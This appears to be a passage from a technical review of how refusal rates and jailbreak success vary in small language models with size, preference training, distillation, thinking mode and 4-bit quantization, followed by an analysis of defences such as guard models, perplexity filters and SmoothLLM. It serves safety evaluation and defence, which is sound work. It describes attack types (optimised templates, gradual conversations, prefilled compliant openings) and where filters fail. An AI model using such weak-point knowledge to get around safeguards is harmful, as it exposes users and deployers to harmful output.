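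The judge may also have contributed to the zeros. All three Qwen3 models, including the one with 4 billion parameters, had an ASR of 0% in Bengali, although Alibaba says that Qwen3 supports 119 languages. The *HarmBench* classifier is a version of Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, and it may miss harmful answers in Bengali. Someone who reads Bengali would have to check the replies to see whether the models refused, wrote nonsense or gave harmful answers that the classifier missed.

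## What size and training say about a model

Knowing a model's size, its scores on general benchmarks and something about its training isn't enough to predict its refusal rate. A larger model in the same family usually answers fewer direct harmful requests, but it may do no better against jailbreaks. A change in training can also outweigh a large difference in size.

Much of the evidence is observational, because researchers compared released models that differ in several ways at once. A controlled comparison changes only one thing, such as a training step. Few controlled comparisons of small models exist, so they deserve extra weight.

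### Why studies disagree about size

Pal found that the attack success rate (ASR) for jailbreak prompts fell steeply with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family it was 70.8% at half a billion parameters, 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family it was 65.6% at 1 billion, 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion. But Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between size and average ASR among their 59 small models. *HarmBench* found no correlation within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, although ASR differed widely between families.

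The range of sizes explains some of the disagreement. Pal's largest drops are between the models with 3 or 7 billion parameters and those with 70 or 72 billion, which are much larger than any that Wang and colleagues tested. Among the smaller models, Pal's trend depends on how unclear replies are counted. Subtracting all of them from the ASR leaves 39.7% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 38.9% for the 7B version, and 40.9% and 36.4% for the two small Llama models, a gap within sampling error. This is a harsh test, but even allowing for that, Pal's evidence for a size effect below 7 billion parameters is weak.

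In other studies, the two small Llama models come out in the opposite order. Average ASR rose from 29.1% at 1 billion parameters to 39.3% at 3 billion across Wang and colleagues' 12 methods, and from 7.4% to 23.5% across Yi and colleagues' five jailbreaks. The size range can't explain this, because the models are the same. Pal also ran both locally, in 4-bit form and with the same sampling settings. The most likely reasons are the choice of jailbreaks and the judge.

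Pal's drop in ASR between 7 and 72 billion parameters is harder to dismiss. The smaller Qwen2.5 model ran locally in 4-bit form and the larger one on a hosted service with its own decoding defaults, which could have exaggerated the gap. Pal notes that running one model both ways would settle this, and the five-city test of hosted models comes close to doing so. With one of the two jailbreak collections, a hosted copy of Qwen2.5 7B had ASRs of 45% to 51%, near the local copy's 51.2% and far above the larger model's 12.6%. Hosting, decoding and 4-bit weights therefore probably explain little of the drop.

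The age of the safety training doesn't explain it well either. The Qwen2.5 models all belong to one generation, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which did best in its family, comes from a slightly older generation than the small Llama models. Alibaba and Meta may still have put more safety work into their large models.

The type of jailbreak is a likely remaining reason for the conflict with *HarmBench*, because Pal used ready-made texts and no machine-optimised attacks. The model families in *HarmBench* were also older, so their large models may have had less safety training than Qwen2.5 72B.

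### One family at four sizes

Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen3 show how much the type of prompt matters.

| Qwen3 model | Direct prompt | One machine-adjusted template | Gradual conversation | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.7% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 60.0% | 38.6% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 22.9% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 40.5% |
| 14B | 20.0% | 95.7% | 45.7% | 40.6% |

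Larger models answered fewer direct harmful requests but did worse against this template and in gradual conversations. But the trend with size can differ even between similar jailbreaks. The 14B model had the lowest ASR of the four models, 10.0%, against the other machine-adjusted template.

Wang and colleagues summarise such trends with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It puts the models in order on each of two measures, such as size and ASR, and compares the two orders. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, *n* is the number of models and there are no ties, then:

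ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

A value of +1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean neither order helps predict the other. In the table, the direct ASR falls at every step up in size, so ρ is −1. From the smallest model to the largest, the ranks for average ASR are 3, 4, 1 and 2, where 1 is the lowest ASR. Every model's two ranks differ by 2, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. Because ρ ignores the size of the gaps, the difference of 0.1 points between the 4B and 14B models affects it as much as a large one would. If those two models swapped ranks, ρ would be −0.8, so a correlation based on four models is very weak evidence.

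Across the 59 models, the correlation between size and average ASR was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the two machine-adjusted templates it was +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models tended to do worse against those. On one of them, for example, SmolLM2's ASR rose from 34.3% at 360 million parameters to 61.4% at 1.7 billion. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models understand such prompts better.

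Yi and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5 show the same pattern. From the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one, the direct ASR fell from 7.9% to 0.8%, but the average jailbreak ASR rose from 34.3% to 50.4%. The rise in jailbreak ASR goes against their general conclusion that safety declines as models shrink.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison of model sizes, because it gave three Qwen3 models the same extra safety training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety.

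| Qwen3 model | Harmful, *HarmBench* prompts | Harmful, StrongREJECT prompts | Harmful, WildJailbreak prompts | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 56.6% | 38.0% | 50.6% | 22.4% |
| 1.7B | 37.4% | 7.7% | 46.6% | 10.8% |
| 4B | 33.7% | 5.8% | 35.2% | 6.8% |

The larger models gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests, so they seem to be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their advantage was smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, especially between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

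Even within a single series, size can be a poor guide to how often a model refuses harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen1.5 answered 11.4% of direct requests at 0.5 billion parameters, 52.9% at 1.8 billion and 11.4% at 4 billion. Testing only the smallest and largest of these models would have missed the much higher rate at 1.8 billion.

### Phi-3.5-mini as an exception

In Pal's test, Phi-3.5-mini did much better than its size would suggest. It has 3.8 billion parameters, and its jailbreak ASR was 25.4%, half that of Qwen2.5 7B. Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, had an ASR of 41.0%.

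Greedy decoding may have helped, but the lead seems real for these jailbreaks. In the five-city test of hosted copies, Phi-3.5-mini averaged an ASR of about 30%, compared with 48% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Phi-3.5-mini's lead doesn't carry over well to other jailbreaks. It averaged 36.1% over Wang and colleagues' 12 methods, barely better than Gemma 2 2B (38.4%) and Llama 3.2 3B (39.3%). In Yi and colleagues' jailbreak tests, it did worse than Llama 3.2 3B (29.8% against 23.5%).

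Microsoft repeatedly red-teamed and retrained the Phi-3 models, which may explain their good results. Wang and colleagues also suggest that carefully chosen training text helped, since the Phi-3 models did well after training on far less text than Llama 3.2 3B. They acknowledge that the models also differ in design and safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

### What general ability predicts

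General ability predicts a model's ASR better than size does, but the direction depends on the type of prompt. Wang and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Models with higher scores tended to answer fewer harmful requests when asked directly (rank correlation −0.71), but more when the conversation built up to the request gradually (+0.54). Both results remained significant after the team corrected for the 65 correlations it had calculated.

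The positive correlation fits the confusion seen in the weakest models, such as MobiLlama, which often lose track of a gradual conversation.

The reason for the negative correlation is less clear. A more capable model may recognise harmful requests more reliably. But companies that can afford to train capable models may also spend more on safety training, in which case the exam score partly reflects the developer's budget. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The amount of training text shows a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.49 for direct requests and a weak +0.14 for gradual conversations.

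Phi-3-mini comes in two versions, one that can take in about 4,000 tokens at a time and one that can take in about 128,000. The long-context version's ASR was 11 to 16 points higher on three types of long jailbreak, but only 3 points higher on direct requests. Being able to read long prompts may make a model easier to jailbreak with them, although Microsoft may have trained the two versions differently in other ways.

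For someone choosing a model, a high exam score is therefore mildly reassuring about whether the model refuses harmful direct requests, but it doesn't justify skipping the jailbreak test and may even call for more jailbreak testing.

### How preference training can weaken refusals

Wang and colleagues compared models that had only supervised fine-tuning with versions that also had a direct preference optimization (DPO) stage. On individual types of prompt, the DPO versions mostly had ASRs 10 to 40 points higher. The averages over all 12 methods moved less:

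| Model | Direct, without DPO | Direct, with DPO | All 12, without DPO | All 12, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2B | 18.6% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube 1.8B | 61.4% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2 1.8B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

These are public models, and their developers may have changed more than the DPO stage. Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals.

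In a controlled test reported in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on data that included refusals, then applied DPO with 60,000 pairs of replies chosen for helpfulness. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by an average of 32.2 points. It fell by 11.7 points on AdvBench and 51.9 on the unsafe part of XSTest, so testing only on AdvBench would have missed most of the drop.

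One version of the model was trained on ordinary web text just before fine-tuning, and another on harmful scenarios with criticism of unsafe replies. The two refused about equally often after fine-tuning, but the second version's refusal rate fell by only 24.0 points during DPO. Two models can therefore have the same refusal rate and respond differently to further training. The protection shrank to about half a point when the harmful scenarios were a tiny share of the model's training text, so it may matter little for most released models. A separate classifier's scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' replies were.

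When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro trained the web-text version on arithmetic, rewarding it for finding greatest common divisors, its refusal rate fell by 16.9 points. A developer who adapts a small model for a harmless task should therefore measure its refusal rate again.

DPO can reduce refusals of harmless prompts without weakening refusals of harmful ones. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model for Hausa, a West African language, that refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after fine-tuning. DPO with refusals as the preferred replies to harmful requests cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. In other cases DPO has no effect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to teach refusals to a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. In one attempt the training scores were almost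 perfect, yet the model's replies to harmful requests didn't change. The developers blame a small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply.

A model's description may say that its developer used DPO, but the useful detail is which replies the preference data favoured.

### Distilled reasoning models

A model distilled from a larger one can learn the larger model's reasoning skills without learning its refusals if the training examples contain few harmful requests.

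DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's step-by-step solutions. It answered 27.1% of Wang and colleagues' direct requests, more than twice the share ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B did. The 7-billion-parameter distilled version answered 51.4%. The two distilled models nearly always began their reasoning by trying to work out how to do what the prompt asked. Yi and colleagues found a larger gap between distilled and ordinary models at 8 billion parameters, where the distilled Llama answered 47.4% of direct requests and Llama 3 answered 5.9%.

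The weakness is mainly in direct requests. Over all 12 methods, the 1.5B model averaged 28.9%, the fourth-lowest figure among the 59 small models.

Wang and colleagues then tested two other 1.5B models distilled from the same family of teachers, with examples of reasoning about safety in their training data. The average ASR was 6.7% for STAR1-R1-Distill-1.5B and 1.6% for RealSafe-R1-1.5B. The models are the same size and have the same family of teachers, so these results are fairly good evidence that the content of the distillation data matters, though the comparison is not a strict experiment.

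Such low figures need a check for false refusals. They also may not hold for other models, since the Qwen3 models in *ThinkSafe* still gave harmful answers to at least a third of the *HarmBench* prompts after training on STAR-1.

### Thinking mode

Some small models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In Qwen3, a switch in the chat template turns this thinking mode on or off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that turning it off inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them is a controlled test of the effect of thinking mode.

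Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran this test at four sizes. A language model judged whether each final answer was unsafe:

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking made the answers less safe at every size, although the difference at 8 billion parameters could be due to chance. When the judge also considered the reasoning, the increases were larger, at 5 to 13 points. That matters on a phone or laptop, where the user can often read the reasoning, because a model may write something harmful there and then refuse in its answer. (The table also shows the unsafe rate falling with size up to 4 billion parameters, but the two larger models ran in 4-bit form, so that part of the comparison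 isn't controlled.)

Jailbreaks can widen the gap. In February 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, reported results for two slightly larger models. These are the shares of replies to AdvBench requests that a guard model labelled safe:

| Model | Direct, thinking off | Direct, thinking on | Jailbreak, thinking off | Jailbreak, thinking on |
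|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.0% | 97.3% | 75.6% | 52.0% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B (Huawei) | 99.8% | 75.0% | 84.3% | 42.1% |

With thinking on, Pangu refused 86.2% of the direct requests, but only 75.0% of its replies were labelled safe. At least 11% of its replies were therefore refusals that were labelled unsafe, possibly because they contained harmful reasoning before the refusal.

Other teams only partly agree. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that thinking raised the share of harmful answers in the 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models, for example from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the 0.6B model riskier but mid-sized ones safer. The studies used different prompts and scoring methods. For the smallest model, both available results suggest that thinking increases risk.

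The label "reasoning model" is by itself a poor guide to how safely a model answers. Latif and colleagues tested two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, and more than half of their answers were unsafe. VibeThinker-3B, also a reasoning model, gave unsafe answers to 18.3% of the prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Llama 3.2 3B, which isn't a reasoning model, gave unsafe answers to 21.8%.

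VibeThinker's figure covers only the 63.8% of prompts for which it produced a final answer. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the figure to 11.7%, even though the model refused no more prompts. A 512-token limit could easily cause missing answers, because a model may reach it while still reasoning. A tester should therefore use the mode the app will use, allow enough tokens for the model to finish, and report missing answers separately.

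## Testing the compressed copy that will be used

The two largest studies of small models mostly tested unquantized weights, but phones and laptops usually run 4-bit copies. Each copy is a *build*, a version of the model's weights with its own number format and conversion method. Kaya notes that a third party often makes the build with a single command. People usually check only that the build is about as capable as the original, and assume that it refuses the same requests.

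### How rounding changes a weight

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values. Four bits allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256. A simple four-bit method splits the weights into groups of 64 and spaces the 16 values evenly between the lowest and highest weight in each group.

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen values have 15 gaps between them, so each step is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05, and the allowed values are −0.30, −0.25 and so on up to 0.45. A weight of 0.118 becomes 0.10, an error of −0.018. A weight of −0.07 becomes −0.05, an error of +0.02. No error can be larger than half a step, or 0.025. With 8 bits the step shrinks to about 0.003, and the largest possible error is 17 times smaller.

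The file also has to store the lowest value and the step for each group. At 16 bits each, these add half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits. A model with 3 billion parameters then needs about 1.7 gigabytes instead of 6. Compression also introduces an error in nearly every weight. In two of Kaya's models, the typical error was about 9% of the size of a typical weight.

Other 4-bit methods leave different errors, so the label "4-bit" isn't enough to identify a compressed copy. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values, MXFP4 spaces its values unevenly, and Q4_K_M is a format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers.

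### Why a changed label on one prompt proves nothing

Kaya sent the same prompts to the 16-bit originals of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B and to several builds of each, using greedy decoding. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. An 8-bit build of each model served as a control, because its rounding errors barely change the probabilities the model assigns to ordinary text.

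Even 8-bit compression changed the wording of most replies. In one test, only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3's exactly matched the uncompressed model's. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, respectively. Kaya reran two of the uncompressed models on 100 prompts and got identical text, so randomness didn't cause the differences. Despite these changes, the share of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points in any model, which is within sampling error.

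This can happen when two tokens are almost equally probable. A tiny error can then change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that token. A model that was almost as likely to refuse as to comply can therefore switch from one to the other.

In the same test, the judge's label changed on 104 of 562 prompts for the 4-bit build of Llama, but the rate of harmful replies stayed the same because 52 replies went from harmless to harmful and 52 went the other way. Someone who published only one of these groups could make the build look either dangerous or safer than the original.

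### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya then tested whether compression changed how often the model complied. In one test, Kaya used 400 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak set, separate from the 200 used for exploration. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them, and its 4-bit build complied with 34.8%. The 95% interval for this drop is 6.2 to 14.0 points. The 8-bit build's rate dropped by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

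The 4-bit build also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognising harm. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before.

The other, harder test gave the model the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and had it continue. Anyone who can do this on their own device could also remove the safety training, so it is not a realistic threat, but it shows how easily refusals fail. According to the judge, Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Llama's rate didn't change, and Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

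Because the judge had missed many harmful replies, Kaya also labelled 800 replies from this test by hand, without seeing which build each came from. They included every pair whose two replies the judge had labelled differently and a random sample of the rest. By Kaya's labels, the increase for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because the sample included only 25 pairs that the judge had labelled harmless. Each of them stands for about 16 prompts, so changing one label could move the estimate by almost 3 points. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, because among the pairs that the judge had split, Kaya found 34 in which only the 4-bit reply was harmful and 9 in which only the original's was.

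### Artificial errors of the same size

Any errors of this size might make Llama more cautious and Qwen less cautious. To test this, Kaya built copies with artificial errors. Some had the real rounding errors shuffled among the weights in each group, and others had random noise of the same overall size. A "mirror" copy reversed the sign of every error, so the example weight of 0.118 would become 0.136 instead of 0.10. Two more copies had half and twice the real error, which would change the same weight to 0.109 and 0.082.

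For each model, the table shows the percentage-point change from the original on the test where its 4-bit build had shifted. A positive number means more harmful replies for Qwen and more compliance for Llama.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
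| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | (faulty build) | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The direction of the shift seems to depend on the specific pattern of rounding errors, not just their size. Copies with shuffled or random errors of similar size hardly shifted on average, while reversing the real build's errors reversed the estimated shift and doubling them made it larger. This would explain why 4-bit builds of the same model can behave so differently.

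The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled copies became less compliant by an average of 4.8 points, almost half the real shift, while its three random copies became slightly more compliant. Some of Llama's shift may therefore come from a general sensitivity to disturbance. Each model also had only six artificial copies, and neither mirror result is significant by itself.

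### Why other studies disagree

Each build has its own errors, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions and both be right about the builds they tested. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence for quantized models, describes these models as especially vulnerable. But Yi and colleagues saw no obvious weakening in AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B, and Wang and colleagues found slightly lower jailbreak ASRs across the Qwen2.5 series, where AWQ lowered the average by 15.9%.

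Wang and colleagues suggest that quantization filters out noise that jailbreaks exploit. The gains they report were largest against machine-optimised text, which depends closely on a model's exact weights, so rounding the weights may simply make these attacks harder to carry out. The gains may not carry over to direct requests or ordinary jailbreak templates.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, reached a much more worrying conclusion. They sent 100 direct harmful prompts to six models, three of them small, and used two measures. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the quantized model's label, refusal or compliance, differs from the original's. *Refusal erosion* counts only the refusals that the quantized model lost. Subtracting the second from the first gives the number of prompts that changed from compliance to refusal:

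| Model | Bits | Labels changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4 | 22 | 10 | 12 |

(This assumes that both percentages are out of all 100 prompts. If erosion is a percentage of the original's refusals instead, the model lost even fewer refusals and gained more.)

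Li and colleagues describe Llama's result as severe degradation, but its 4-bit build refused 11 more prompts than the original. Phi-3.5-mini's lost and gained refusals nearly cancelled out. The 4-bit builds no longer refused 5 and 10 of the prompts that the originals had refused, respectively, but this doesn't show that either model became more likely to comply overall.

The figures also don't firmly establish that Llama became safer. The keyword rule used to judge replies counted any reply containing words such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with a warning attached would count as a refusal. Replies were also limited to 64 tokens.

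Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reports far bigger losses for the same Llama model. The study covers 51 combinations of model and number format across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. On direct requests, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell by 23 and 21 points. According to a language-model judge, no Q4_K_M build changed by more than 3 points, which fits Kaya's finding that this format shifted neither model.

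The drops Kadadekar found for AWQ and GPTQ are hard to reconcile with Kaya's table, where the AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B barely changed and the GPTQ build complied less. However, Kaya used jailbreak prompts, and the two studies used different conversions. Rounding also may not be the only cause of Kadadekar's drops, because a text quality score rose by more than 8 points in both builds of Llama 3.2 1B, and rounding normally makes text slightly worse. A different chat template or program could change both quality and refusals, as when Gemma 4 E2B stopped refusing without its template. Running the original and the builds in the same program with identical input would show whether rounding alone caused the drops.

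Results for Qwen3 4B conflict too. In *Jagged Robustness*, the model fulfilled 14.7% of 300 SORRY-Bench requests before compression, 19.0% after compression with one 4-bit method and 11.0% after compression with AWQ. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) sent the model 313 StrongREJECT requests and found that it gave harmful answers to 4.8% of them at both 16 bits and 4 bits. The two studies used different prompts, judges and rounding methods, and *Jagged Robustness* put five worked examples before each request.

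The 4.3-point rise to 19.0% is a net increase of 13 prompts, which may be noise. In Kaya's harder test, 4-bit rounding changed between 8% and 18.5% of labels. If it changed 8% here, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the rise would be significant, but at 18% the standard error would be 2.4 points and the rise could be chance.

Very small models can also become incoherent when compressed to 4 bits. In *Jagged Robustness*, the fulfilment rate of Qwen3 1.7B rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%. These shares add up to 119.6%, so the judge must have counted at least 19% of all replies as fulfilling the request even though they were too repetitive to pass the coherence check. Much of the apparent rise in harmful answers could therefore be incoherent text.

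### Good text doesn't show that refusals survived

A compressed build that writes as well as the original still needs a safety test. Kadadekar found that in 9 of 51 pairs, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while a quality score fell by no more than 2 points or rose. These included 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Even if the setup exaggerated some of the drops in refusal, a quality check would have missed them.

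Kaya provides cleaner evidence, measuring how much probability each build gave to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. MXFP4 reduced this probability the most in all three models, yet it barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies. The probability fell much less in Llama 3.2 3B's standard 4-bit build than in Qwen's, but Llama's rate of harmful replies changed more. In the Llama copy with half the rounding error, the probability fell so little that a routine check would probably have missed the drop, but compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

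Internal measurements haven't proved a substitute for testing the model's answers either. Kaya measured how far each build moved the model's internal values along a direction associated with refusal, and found similar movements in builds whose behaviour hadn't changed. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' test of the 4-bit Qwen3 4B, internal signs of willingness to comply shifted towards dangerous prompts, but the share of harmful answers stayed the same.

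### Comparing the original with the shipped build

The most direct test is to send the same prompts to the original model and to the exact file that users will get. Both should run in the same program, with the same template, system prompt and length limit. Kaya compared the llama.cpp build with a 16-bit copy that also ran in llama.cpp, so that a difference between programs wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of rounding. An 8-bit build should be tested the same way to show how many labels change when the rounding errors are very small. Kaya ran everything on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so this testing doesn't require a data centre.

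The prompts should include direct requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests, in every language the app supports. In tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found that quantization harmed safety more in other languages than in English. Harmless requests also expose faults unrelated to refusal. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes continued past the end of its reply and generated the user's next message.

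Whoever labels the replies shouldn't know which build wrote them. If there isn't time to read everything, the pairs that the judge labelled differently should come first, along with a random sample of the others. The tester then sorts the prompts into four groups. These are the counts for Llama 3.2 3B on Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts:

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
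| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

The original complied with 126 + 54 = 180 prompts (45.0%) and the 4-bit build with 126 + 13 = 139 (34.8%). The difference depends only on the *discordant* prompts, the 54 and 13 on which the two disagree. With the formulas for paired requests, it is (13 − 54) / 400 = −10.25 points, and the standard error is:

√( 67 − 41²/400 ) / 400 = 1.98 points

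The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −14.1 to −6.4 points. Kaya's interval, from repeatedly resampling the prompts, is almost the same.

McNemar's test asks how surprising the split would be if quantization had no overall effect. In that case a discordant prompt would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test therefore ignores the other 333 prompts and calculates the chance that 67 tosses come out at least as unevenly as 54 to 13:

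p = 2 × [ C(67, 0) + C(67, 1) + … + C(67, 13) ] / 2⁶⁷ ≈ 0.00000045

Here C(67, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 67 prompts. The resulting *p* is less than one in two million, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the 67 changed labels had instead split 36 to 31, *p* would be above 0.6.

A high *p* doesn't show that a build is safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. If a sixth of the labels change, as they did here, the 95% interval around the difference is about ±8 points with 100 prompts and ±4 points with 400. A tester can conclude that nothing important changed if the whole interval lies within the largest change they decided in advance to accept. Kaya allowed 5 points either way and used a 90% interval, which is standard for this purpose.

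Testing several builds raises the chance that one will seem to differ from the original by luck. Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Repeating a surprising result on new prompts also helps. Qwen3 4B's 4-bit build complied 10 percentage points more often than the original on Kaya's 200 exploratory prompts, but on the 400 new ones the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction.

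If the shipped build shifts in the wrong direction, Kaya suggests using an 8-bit build where memory allows, since none of the 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction. For a 3-billion-parameter model, that takes about 3.2 gigabytes instead of 1.7. If an 8-bit build won't fit, another 4-bit format may do better. Q4_K_M is a reasonable first choice, but it needs the same test.

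## Adding a filter or another defence and measuring again

If the release build still answers too many harmful requests, its developer can add a filter, change the text the model receives or train it further. Each defence works much better on some kinds of prompts than on others, so the developer has to repeat both the direct and the jailbreak tests with the defence in place.

### How the defences work

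A guard model can check the prompt, the reply or both. If it labels the prompt unsafe, the app returns a stock refusal and the small model doesn't run. However, the user may have disguised the request in the prompt. The reply is often plainer, but checking it means the user has to wait for both models.

A perplexity filter doesn't look for harm at all. It uses a language model to measure how unexpected the text is:

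perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token given the tokens before it) )

The sum runs over the *n* tokens of the text. Ordinary writing has low perplexity, and the odd strings produced by programs that optimise jailbreaks have high perplexity. But the filter can miss a short string in a long prompt if it scores the prompt as a whole. Suppose 180 tokens of normal text have an average −log p of 3, and 20 tokens of gibberish have an average of 9. The perplexity is about 20 for the normal text, 8,100 for the gibberish and only 37 for the whole prompt. The filter therefore scores the prompt in short windows and blocks it if any window is over the limit.

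Retokenization splits the prompt into different tokens than usual before the model reads it. This disrupts text that a program has tuned to the model's exact tokens, but it may also cause the model to misread ordinary words.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority. If each of five copies independently gets a harmful answer with probability *q*, the chance that most of them do is:

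10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

That is 16% when *q* is 30% and 84% when *q* is 70%. Voting helps only if the typos break the jailbreak more often than not, and it could slightly hurt a model that answers most direct requests. It also requires generating five replies to every prompt, which is a lot of computation for a phone.

A safety reminder is a few sentences in the system prompt or around the user's message telling the model to respond responsibly. Adversarial training changes the model's weights instead. A program writes jailbreaks against the current model, the developer trains the model to refuse them, and the cycle repeats with new jailbreaks.

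### Calculating the rate after filtering

For a filter that reads prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) afterwards follows from two numbers:

rate after = rate before × (1 − c)

Here *c* is the share of otherwise successful prompts that the filter catches. Take an invented filter and 400 requests, with the starting rates that Pal measured for Llama 3.2 1B:

| | Direct prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
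|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the filter | 64 (16%) | about 262 (65.6%) |
| Share of those that the filter catches | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful answers with the filter | about 6 (1.6%) | about 131 (33%) |

Jailbreak prompts succeed four times as often as direct ones without the filter and twenty times as often with it. A developer who tested only direct prompts would see a 90% drop in successes and not know that a third of the jailbreaks still worked. To bring the jailbreak rate down to the direct-prompt rate of 1.6%, the filter would have to catch 97.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

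The filter's overall accuracy should not be used in place of *c*, because accuracy also counts prompts that the model would have refused without the filter. The model refuses 336 of the 400 direct prompts on its own. Suppose the filter catches 330 of those, but only 32 of the 64 that get a harmful answer. Its accuracy is then 362 out of 400, or 90.5%. Putting that into the formula would give an ASR of 1.5%, when the true figure is 8%. Adding harmless prompts to the test can make accuracy even more misleading. If the filter also correctly passes 594 out of 600 harmless prompts, its accuracy rises to 95.6%, but the ASR is still 8%.

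This can easily happen, because wording that gets past a model's safety training may also get past a filter trained on similar examples.

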